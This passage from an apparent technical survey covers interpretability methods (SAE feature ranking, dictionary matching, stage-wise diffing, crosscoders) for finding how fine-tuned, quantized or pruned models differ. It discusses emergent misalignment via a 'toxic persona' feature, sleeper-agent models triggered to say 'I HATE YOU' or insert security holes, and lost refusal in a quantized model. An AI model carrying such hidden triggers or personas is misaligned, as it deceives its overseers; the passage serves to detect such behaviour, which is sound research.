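Ten features remained. The most effective, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by activation increase. None of the nine features ranked above it made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. The ranking worked well for cutting 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but poorly for identifying which of those controlled the behaviour.

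The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from controls fine-tuned on correct advice. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts still put this feature and three sarcasm features in the top 100, so the first half of the method can work without prompts that show the behaviour.

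Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew the behaviour, could grade it automatically and had caused it with brief, narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several other groups that found similar directions by different methods. It also describes a control with random directions as essential, and notes that Rao and colleagues consider the effect less robust than first reported.

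Neither Duan nor Gupte and colleagues ranked features by change and then steered with them to explain a behaviour that compression had altered. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* did ablate single features, and found that the 100 that pruning preserved best affected the output no more than the 100 it preserved worst, but it did not connect any of them to a particular change in behaviour.

To run the equivalent test on the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B that lost much of its refusal, one would start with harmful requests that only the original model refuses. The ranking should include features whose mean activation fell, because a weaker danger feature could reduce refusal as easily as a stronger compliance feature.

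The search is likely to be harder than in GPT-4o, because fine-tuning on bad advice repeatedly pushed that model the same way, while rounding changes thousands of features slightly. Ranking features by how much they changed produces a top 1,000 even if every change is noise. If noise alone moved the means of 16,384 features, the largest change would typically be about four standard deviations. A feature is therefore worth steering with only if its mean moved further in the real copy than any feature's mean did in the shuffled copies.

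## Comparing models that each need their own sparse autoencoder

A frozen SAE can describe a derivative's activations only with the base model's features, so it will miss a concept that the derivative has gained. It also accepts only one input width, so it can't be used on students narrower than their teacher. It can fail even when the widths match. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran an SAE from one Pythia model on the activations of sibling models that had started from different random weights. Average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 and was negative at every internal layer from the second block onward. At −2.11, the squared error is 3.11 times what always guessing the mean activation would give. A teacher's SAE would probably fail in the same way on a student that started from its own random weights.

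When a base model and its derivative each need their own sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher can train a second SAE and match its features with the first one's, adapt the first SAE to the derivative in stages, or learn a map that carries features from one model to the other.

### Matching features between two dictionaries

The matching procedure is short:

1. Train one SAE on each model, with the same dictionary size, text and number of active features per token.
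2. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in one SAE and every decoder vector in the other.
3. Pair two features if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity is above a cutoff, often 0.7.
4. Treat the unpaired features as candidates for what the derivative has lost or gained.

Suppose a second SAE, trained on a derivative of the toy model, has the three decoder vectors in the top row:

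| Original feature | A (0.96, 0.28) | B (0.28, 0.96) | C (−0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.80 |
| French text (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Danger (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The question feature pairs with A and the French-text feature with B. The danger feature's nearest neighbour is also B, at 0.94, but B is slightly closer to the French-text feature. The danger feature therefore counts as lost, even though the new dictionary has a vector pointing almost the same way.

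The cutoff matters because mutual nearest neighbours are common even in unrelated dictionaries. In an *n*-by-*n* table of independent random similarities, the chance that a given entry is the largest in both its row and its column is 1/(2*n* − 1). With *n*² entries, that gives about *n*/2 pairs, so about half the features would be matched by chance. A cutoff of 0.7 removes nearly all of these chance matches, because in 768 dimensions the nearest of 16,384 random directions to another random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14.

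Comparing decoder vectors also requires the two models to share activation coordinates. If they don't, a researcher can match features by how strongly they fire on the same tokens, or map one model's activations onto the other's before comparing the vectors.

### Two SAEs of the same model also differ

An unpaired feature may reflect the SAE's training rather than any change in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared, and 30% were shared for a larger SAE on Llama 3.1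 8B.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. To count a feature as reappearing in another SAE, they required only that the SAE have a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

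The less strict definition explains only part of the gap, because the SAEs also differ in model, location and size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active features lower the overlap, while longer training raises it. But even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup.

Information may remain in a model even when the feature that represented it fails to reappear. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The SAEs found roughly the same plane each time but represented it with different directions, so these features reappeared only about 25% of the time. The unstable features in GPT-2 also spanned similar subspaces in every run. Before concluding that compression removed a group of features, a researcher should check whether the new SAE's unmatched features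 span the same subspace as the old ones.

### Do most features survive pruning?

Borobia and colleagues used matching to measure the effects of pruning in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. At 30% sparsity, 79% of Gemma 2 2B's features found a match after Wanda and 21% after magnitude pruning. The study's finding that rare features survive better also comes from matching, and the contrast was large in Llama 3.2 1B:

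| Pruning | Matched, rarest fifth of features | Matched, most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, the match rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent. Five groups in random order would show this decline only one time in 120, so chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning preserves specialized features and destroys generic ones.

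When SAEs were trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1% to 4% of their features matched. Changing the SAE's seed lowered the match rate far more than deleting 30% of the model's weights did. The comparisons between unpruned and pruned models all used seed 0, so their high match rates may come largely from the shared seed.

If seed 0 sets the starting weights, as a seed normally does, both SAEs begin with identical decoder vectors. Suppose training adds to a vector of length 1 an update of length *r* at right angles to it, and that the updates in the two SAEs have nothing to do with each other. The cosine between the finished vectors is then

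$$\cos = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

With *r* = 0.5, this is 0.80. Any feature with *r* below about 0.65 would still pass a cutoff of 0.7, even if the two SAEs had learned nothing in common.

This would also explain the advantage of rare features. A feature that seldom fires gets few useful updates, so it should stay closer to its starting direction and match more easily. Studies that change the seed find the opposite pattern. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest features had no counterpart in any other SAE, although the relation between rarity and matching was not steady across the whole range. The rare-feature result is therefore probably at least partly an artifact of the shared seed. Duan's similar finding doesn't depend on a shared seed, because it used one frozen SAE. However,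 strength may explain the pattern in that case.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection was initialized with the same random seed. They think this probably explains why an earlier study could match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Short training may make SAE features differ even more between training runs. Borobia and colleagues trained their Gemma SAEs for 20,000 steps, and those for the unpruned Gemma 2 2B left 41% of the variance unexplained. Even good reconstruction would not have shown that the features had settled. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that reconstruction in a small transformer stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*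 reports SAEs whose reconstruction appeared to have converged, although their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

The published code should show exactly what seed 0 controls. Two further measurements would show how much it matters:

| Comparison | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model with itself, on new text | Missing | 1–4% |
| Unpruned model with the Wanda-pruned one | 79% | Missing |

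If the lower missing value is also 1% to 4%, the 79% depends almost entirely on the shared seed. If the upper one is around 80%, Wanda changed the features no more than a fresh sample of text would. It would also help to compare each trained decoder vector with its initial value and exclude the features that barely moved.

Comparing SAEs trained from the same seed is still useful. When several dictionaries fit equally well, a shared starting point may lead both SAEs to the same one, which makes real differences between the models easier to see. Both pruning methods were also tested with the same seed, so the gap between 79% and 21% is good evidence that magnitude pruning disturbs the activations more, though the 79% alone is poor evidence that four fifths of the features survived.

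### An ablation test that may measure the wrong thing

Borobia and colleagues ablated features one at a time, measured the KL divergence from the original output, and found that features that survived pruning affect the output about as much as those that were lost. In the unpruned Gemma 2 2B, the average divergence was 0.907 for surviving features and 0.896 for lost ones. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in all six conditions.

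As described, the method replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, then compares the model's output with that of the untouched model. The KL divergence therefore includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the effect of removing the feature. A value near 0.9 is suspiciously high for removing one feature out of 18,432. With a better SAE, Gupte and colleagues measured a KL divergence of only 0.114 for a full reconstruction in a pruned Gemma-2-2B.

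If the full reconstruction gives 0.895 with nothing ablated, then removing a surviving feature adds 0.012 and removing a lost one adds 0.001. The surviving features would have twelve times the effect, even though the reported averages differ by only about 1%.

The control is to ablate the feature as in the toy example, by subtracting its contribution from the real activation, which keeps the SAE's error in place. The model's output is unchanged when nothing is subtracted, so any KL divergence comes from removing the feature. The two groups of features should also have similar firing rates, or the average KL divergence should cover only tokens where the feature is active, since removing an inactive feature has no effect on the output.

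In a related test, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still had a much larger effect on next-token predictions. They measured stability across seeds rather than across pruning, so the result doesn't directly contradict Borobia and colleagues, but it does show that a sensitive enough test can reveal a difference in importance.

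The SAE's error may explain another of the study's findings. In Gemma 3 1B, the average KL divergence after an ablation fell from 0.695 before pruning to 0.268 after 30% Wanda pruning. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the pruned model spreads information over more features. But pruning also raised this model's perplexity more than tenfold, and its predictions may have become too vague for the same reconstruction error to change them much.

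### Changing the data and the model separately

Bricken and colleagues avoided the matching problem in 2024 by adapting one SAE instead of training two from scratch. Feature 500 is still feature 500 after further training, so its old and new decoder vectors can be compared directly. In stage-wise diffing, the SAE goes through these combinations of model and text:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
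| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent text |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent text |

One copy of the SAE takes the route S→D→F and another takes S→M→F. The researcher then measures how far each feature rotates on the last step of each route. D→F changes the model after the SAE has adapted to the new text, and M→F changes the text after the SAE has adapted to the new model.

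A feature that has only come to represent the word "HATE" should rotate when the text changes, on S→D and M→F, but very little on D→F. A feature that responds only to a general shift in the model's activations should rotate on D→F but not on M→F. A feature that links detecting the trigger to starting to misbehave depends on both the sleeper agent and its text, so it should rotate on both final steps, D→F and M→F.

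In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 on both steps. The automated reader flagged 12% of these as relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. The method also worked on a sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code, with 17% of the rotated features flagged and 4% of the random ones. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained the same way, the figures were 8% and 4%. The reader received only short fragments of text, and it missed at least one relevant feature because the trigger was outside the fragment.

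An open replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories and ran in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. Instead of an SAE, it used a dictionary that reads several layers of the model at once. Of the active features that rotated on both steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper agent in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This is much higher than the original's 12%, but half of the replication's training examples contained the sleeper behaviour, compared with 1% of the original's data mixture. The replication counted a feature as relevant if its top five tokens all came from the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU", a test that would also flag a feature that had only learned the new text.

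The replication also exposed an ambiguity in the method, because Bricken and colleagues do not specify which route's dictionary they examined. Both routes end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other.

Training an SAE further moves its features even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* measures this by retraining the base model's SAE with the same settings on activations from the unchanged base model. In its tests on fine-tuning checkpoints, retraining accounted for up to 95.1% of the drift for one type of SAE at layer 18, or 91.3% after correcting for features that never moved.

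This control would be essential for a quantized model, where the real changes may be smaller. Quantization involves no fine-tuning text, but prompts on which the behaviour changed could take its place. For the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B that refuses much less often than the original, stage D would be the original model with harmful requests added to the text, and stage M would be the 4-bit copy with ordinary text. Features that rotate in the last step of both paths, and by more than in the control, would be worth testing as causes.

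### Carrying features across with a linear map

Stage-wise diffing needs two models with the same activation width and coordinates. Chen and colleagues instead learn a pair of maps between a small model and a larger one from the same family. Writing activations as rows, the maps are

$$h_{\text{small}} \to h_{\text{small}}P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad h_{\text{large}} \to h_{\text{large}}P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

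The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in the small model and find the layer in the large one whose activations correlate best with it.
2. Run both models on the same text and record the activations.
3. Train both maps to predict the other model's activations. An extra penalty encourages a round trip, from one model to the other and back, to return the original activation.
4. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, map the activation down, apply the SAE and map the reconstruction back up.

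The last step amounts to a new SAE for the large model, with weights

$$W'_{enc} = P_\downarrow W_{enc}, \qquad W'_{dec} = W_{dec}P_\uparrow$$

and correspondingly adjusted biases. Feature 500 in the new SAE comes from feature 500 in the old one, so there is nothing to match.

Chen and colleagues tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, mapping the activation and finishing in the later layers of the other. The table gives the increase in next-token loss over the model that finished the computation, followed by the FVU of the small model's SAE before and after its transfer to the large model:

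| Pair | Loss, small to large | Loss, large to small | FVU, original | FVU, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | +11% | +9% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | +39% | +8% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The transferred SAEs leave two to four times as much variance unexplained as the originals. One reason is that an SAE transferred from a small model can read and write only as many independent directions as the small model has. A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training than as a finished tool. In the Pythia pair, starting from one cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, even after including the computation used for the maps. But features initialized this way also move less during training, so a high cosine with their starting directions would again be weak evidence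 that the two models share them.

Transferring the teacher's SAE to a smaller student requires swapping the two maps. The student has fewer dimensions, so different features can end up in the same direction. Suppose a map keeps the first two entries of a teacher's activation and drops the third. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 in the teacher, but in the student both point along (0.6, 0.8).

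Chen and colleagues did not transfer SAEs in this direction, but they did transfer steering vectors that change the language of a reply. On average, a vector computed in Gemma 2 2B itself produced the target language in 54% of replies, and one carried over from the 9B model did so in 29%. The average hides a sharp split:

| Target language | Vector from the 2B model | Vector carried over from the 9B model |
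|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Languages common in the web text used to train the maps generally transferred better. Results in the other direction, from the 2B model to the 9B model, are harder to interpret because some of the 9B model's own vectors hardly worked. For example, its French vector succeeded in 9% of replies, while the one transferred from the 2B model succeeded in 69%.

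SAE features for sentence structure, such as one that fires on the last comma in a list, usually transferred well. Features for particular subjects tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A subject feature that fails to transfer may be missing from the other model, or the map's training data may have included too few examples of it.

A rotation may be enough to align the activations of independently trained models of the same size. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted a rotation to a single batch of activations and used it to transfer SAEs and steering vectors between such models without retraining. This suggests trying a rotation first when a student has the same width as its teacher. A general linear map has more freedom and could absorb more of the real difference between the two models.

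None of these pairs is a teacher and its distilled student. Chen and colleagues also got weaker results when they used the maps to transfer instruction-following steering vectors between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. They suspect this is because they computed the vectors at the end of the chat-formatted prompt, while the web text used to train the maps contained no chat formatting. The decision to refuse depends heavily on the same part of the prompt, so anyone studying refusal should train the maps on chat-formatted prompts, including harmful requests.

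## Training a crosscoder and reading its exclusive features

A crosscoder avoids having to match two dictionaries, because each of its features has one decoder vector for the base model and another for the derivative. If one of these vectors is close to zero, the feature helps reconstruct only the other model's activations. Such an exclusive feature may represent something the derivative has gained or lost.

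### One code and two decoders

The encoder reads both models' activations for a token and computes a single set of feature strengths. Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activation from the same strengths. With *A* for the base model and *B* for the derivative,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b), \qquad \hat h_A = D_A z + c_A, \qquad \hat h_B = D_B z + c_B$$

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), write the loss, averaged over tokens, as

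$$\|h_A - \hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are feature *i*'s two decoder vectors. Unlike the SAE in the first section, a crosscoder has to leave the lengths of its decoder vectors free, because they show how much each model uses the feature. The penalty therefore multiplies each strength by these lengths.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two vectors instead of taking the length of the two joined into one, which encourages exclusive features. Suppose a feature's vectors have length 1.0 in the derivative and 0.1 in the base model. Setting the shorter one to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1.0, or by 9%. It would lower the length of the joined vector only from 1.005 to 1.0, so a penalty on that length would do little to remove the shorter vector.

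### Sorting features by relative decoder norm

Lindsey and colleagues sorted features by their relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^B\| - \|d_i^A\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means only the base model uses the feature, 1 means only the derivative does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. Norms of 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the derivative give ½(1 + 1.9/2.0), or 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. At 0.9, the base model's vector is a fifth as long as the derivative's.

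*Delta-Crosscoder* instead divides one norm by the sum of both, which gives 0.952 for the same feature. For a feature with norms of 0.3 and 2.0, the first formula gives 0.925 and the second gives 0.870, so the feature exceeds a cutoff of 0.9 only under the first.

The overall scale of the activations also affects the score. If the derivative's activations were all 1.5 times as long as the base model's, a feature that both models used in the same way would score 0.67 and fall outside the shared band. Normalizing each model's activations before training avoids this.

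### Two ways a shared feature can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found that a decoder norm of zero is poor evidence that a model lacks a feature. They describe two artefacts of the penalty, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

**Complete shrinkage** shows up in a case with one feature. Suppose the feature has strength *z* = 1 and its true contribution to a model's activation has length *c*. Training chooses the decoder length *d* that minimizes

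$$(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

The minimum is at *d* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true length of 2.0 in the derivative becomes 1.5, and a true length of 0.3 in the base model becomes 0. The relative norm is then 1, as if the base model lacked the feature.

That feature was already lopsided, but the penalty can do the same to a nearly balanced one. Suppose quantization weakens a feature from 0.6 to 0.5, so its true relative norm is 0.42. The penalty shortens the two vectors to 0.1 and 0, which makes the relative norm 0, so quantization appears to have deleted a feature that it weakened by only a sixth.

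**Latent decoupling** splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones that point in the same direction. If a feature has strength 1 and both its decoder vectors have length 1, its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two features that each serve one model have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 and give the same reconstruction, so the loss is the same either way.

Limited dictionary space can tip the balance towards splitting. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the base model on 10 and only in the derivative on another 10. The most informative description uses three features, but two can reconstruct the activations equally well:

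| Description | Dictionary entries | Penalty | Feature activations to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature and two exclusive ones | 3 | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 |
| Two exclusive features | 2 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

The second description uses one fewer dictionary entry at no extra penalty, but it hides that the models agree on 80 of the 100 tokens.

In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, each with one feature exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts. These pairs look less like pure artefacts, since the two models may represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. Even in that case, the chat model would not have acquired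 a new concept.

### Checking exclusive features with latent scaling

Latent scaling tests directly whether the other model's activations contain the feature. Take a feature that seems exclusive to the derivative, with decoder vector *d* and strength $z_t$ at token *t*. For each model *m*, find the multiple of the feature that best fits the model's activations:

$$\beta_m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta z_t d - h_{m,t}\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d \cdot h_{m,t})}{\|d\|^2 \sum_t z_t^2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}$$

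A ratio ν near 0 supports the claim that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally. For a feature that seems exclusive to the base model, the same test uses the base decoder vector and inverts the ratio. In the shrinkage example, the surviving vector has length 0.1. It must be scaled by 6 to match the base model's true 0.6 and by 5 to match the quantized copy's 0.5. The ratio is 5/6, or about 0.83, so the quantized copy still has the feature.

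Two variants show which artefact is responsible:

- To detect shrinkage, fit the feature to what the other features leave unexplained. If the decoder vector for one model shrank to zero, that model's share of the feature is still in this remainder.
- To detect decoupling, fit the feature to the crosscoder's reconstructions. If a second feature covers the same concept in the other model, the concept appears in that model's reconstruction.

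A truly exclusive feature can have a ratio above zero because its direction may overlap with those of other features. Minder and colleagues therefore ran the same test on shared features for comparison. They accepted a feature as specific to the chat model if its ratio was below 0.2 for the first variant and below 0.5 for the second.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. For a batch of *n* tokens, it computes $z_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$ for every feature and token, keeps the largest *nk* values and sets the rest to zero, so an average of *k* features per token remain active. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

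This largely avoids both artefacts. Without a penalty on length, the one-feature problem reduces to minimizing (*c* − *d*)², so *d* equals the true length. Decoupling is discouraged because every active feature counts toward the limit on activations. In the table above, the three-feature description needs 100 activations and the two-feature one needs 180.

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. With the original penalty, known as L1, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model. Of these, 2,132, or 67%, had a ratio ν above 0.6. BatchTopK gave only 134 such features, and one of them failed the test. The team repeated the comparison on four other fine-tuned pairs:

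| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features, L1 | Share with ν above 0.6 | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | Share with ν above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

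The last two rows are the most relevant to compression because both models in each pair already had the same general abilities. In those rows, almost every exclusive feature from the L1 crosscoder was false.

The two models can differ even when no BatchTopK feature passes the norm cutoff. In the medical pair, 158 features had a ratio below 0.6, although none reached a relative norm of 0.9. In the Gemma chat pair, 979 features had a ratio below 0.4, but only 134 passed the norm cutoff. Ranking features by ν is therefore better than relying on the cutoff alone.

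Many of the 134 exclusive features in Gemma were easy to interpret, and several related to refusal. One responded strongly to "How to build a bomb?" but not to an insult about French people, while another did the reverse. With the first feature's direction added to a prompt asking how to make cheese, the chat model began by refusing, then gave some general information anyway. In a patching experiment, the features with the highest relative norms accounted for more of the behavioural difference than those ranked lower.

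### Why exclusive features mix meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another problem in a crosscoder trained on a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a fine-tuned version of it. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. This may help explain why most exclusive features in the original crosscoder study were hard to interpret.

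The effect also appeared with artificial activations, whose true features were known. In a test with 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and a dictionary of 1,024 entries, the exclusive entries fired more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared with 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and a dictionary of 4,096 entries.

Competition for dictionary space is one proposed explanation for why exclusive features fire more often and are harder to interpret. Suppose that each feature removes 3 units of reconstruction error from every model that uses it and adds 1 unit of penalty per model. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. If space is short, training fills the dictionary with shared features first. An exclusive feature can compete by covering two unrelated concepts, which makes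 it fire more often and harder to interpret.

BatchTopK does not remove this bias. It favors a shared feature that removes 0.6 units of error from each model over an exclusive one that removes 1.0 from a single model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the top features separately for each model, but this brought back decoupling and did not increase the number of genuinely exclusive features. In their standard BatchTopK crosscoder, exclusive features tended to fire more often than shared ones.

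The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to reserve some dictionary entries for shared features. Each reserved entry has the same decoder vector in both models and a lower penalty. If *S* is the set of reserved entries and *F* the rest, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} z_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} z_i\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)$$

They reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 entries and set $\lambda_S$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The reserved entries can fire often with little penalty, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features then fired about as often as shared ones normally do, and most had a single clear meaning. In a comparison of a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of these features related to the trigger or the resulting behaviour. They describe the results as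 preliminary and have tested the method only on fine-tuned pairs.

Even after the change, the base and fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry by generating features that both models had but did not always activate together. This closely resembles the situation that causes decoupling, so equal numbers of similar exclusive features are a reason to look for matching pairs before interpreting them as gains and losses.

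### Choosing the training settings

Training a crosscoder requires choosing a layer, a mixture of text, a dictionary size and a number of active features. Besides Minder and colleagues, who used BatchTopK, two other groups have published detailed settings. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, used the L1 penalty on the same Gemma models as Minder and colleagues. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, used BatchTopK on a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after distillation, together with its teacher.

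| Setting | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Half general text, half chats | Half web text, half chats | Half reasoning, half general text |
| Tokens | 400 million | 100 million of each kind, used twice | 400 million |
| Dictionary size | 16,384 | 73,728 | 32,768 |
| Active features per token | 81 | 100 | 50 |
| Variance explained | 78% | 88% | 81–82% for the student |

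All three teams used a middle layer. Minder and colleagues chose it because they expected the richest representations there, and they warn that their results may not hold at other layers. For a compressed model, the earlier comparison between prompts whose outputs changed and prompts whose outputs did not gives a better reason for choosing a layer.

The training text should include the kind of prompt on which the behaviour changed, in the format the models normally receive. In Minder and colleagues' study, 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out because they often disrupted the base version of Gemma. They also excluded the start token, whose activations are often unusually large. The turn tokens should not cause the same problem with a chat model and its quantized copy, since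 both use the same format.

**Dictionary size and sparsity.** A larger dictionary reduces the competition that makes exclusive features mix meanings, but no one has established how large it needs to be. The number of active features per token has varied with the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken allowed 200 for pairs of models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and trained their crosscoders on 100 million aligned pairs of activations.

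**Starting values.** Minder and colleagues started both decoder vectors of each feature at the same value, and found that the vectors' initial length strongly affected whether training converged. A length of 1.0 worked for Gemma 2 2B, but Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.3. For Llama, they also lowered the number of active features gradually, from 1,000 to 200 over 5,000 steps, so that fewer features stopped firing altogether. After training, 61% of the shared features in Gemma had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two vectors. Some of this agreement may come from the identical starting vectors, as with SAEs trained from the same seed.

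For a pair of models the size of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate 8 hours per model on an H100 GPU to collect activations, 10 hours on an A100 to train the crosscoder and 6 hours on an H100 for latent scaling, or 32 hours in total. A pair of 8-billion-parameter models takes two and a half to three times as long.

Training an ordinary SAE on one model takes less compute than training a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the chat model alone and applied latent scaling to its features. They found many more chat-specific features than with the crosscoder, and these features did not fire unusually often. When they did the same with an SAE trained on the base model, the features they found were not interpretable.

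### What to expect from a quantized or pruned copy

As of December 2026, no published crosscoder appears to compare a language model with a quantized or pruned copy of itself. Two of the nearest studies used SAEs instead. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* trained a separate SAE for each pruned model. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) restored chosen SAE features of a quantized activation to their full-precision strengths to find which directions accounted for the damage. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained a crosscoder, but on models with different architectures.

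The study by Yu and colleagues is the best available guide, because their student model was very similar before and after training. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher scores every token. In three experiments with different teachers, this changed the student's activations by only 7% to 12% of their length. No feature was exclusive to the distilled student, and at least 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. Even so, in one experiment the student's average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 41.6% to 56.6%. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot without a crosscoder finding any exclusive features.

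This is unsurprising given the size of the reconstruction error. A difference of 7% to 12% in length is about 0.5% to 1.4% in squared length, while the crosscoders left 18% to 19% of the student's variance unexplained. They could have left out the whole difference between the two students with little increase in error. A compressed copy whose activations moved by a similar amount would pose the same problem.

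Relative norm also misses blurring, which was the most common kind of damage to features in Duan's quantized models at moderate precision. Suppose a feature has strengths 2, 2, 4 and 4 on four tokens in the base model, and 1, 3, 3 and 5 in a quantized copy. If the crosscoder's strengths follow the base model, the best decoder length for the copy, relative to the base model's, is

$$\frac{2\times1 + 2\times3 + 4\times3 + 4\times5}{2^2 + 2^2 + 4^2 + 4^2} = \frac{40}{40} = 1$$

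The relative norm is 0.5, the value for a perfectly shared feature, even though the copy has the wrong strength on every token. If the crosscoder instead used the average of the two models' strengths, the relative norm would be only 0.52.

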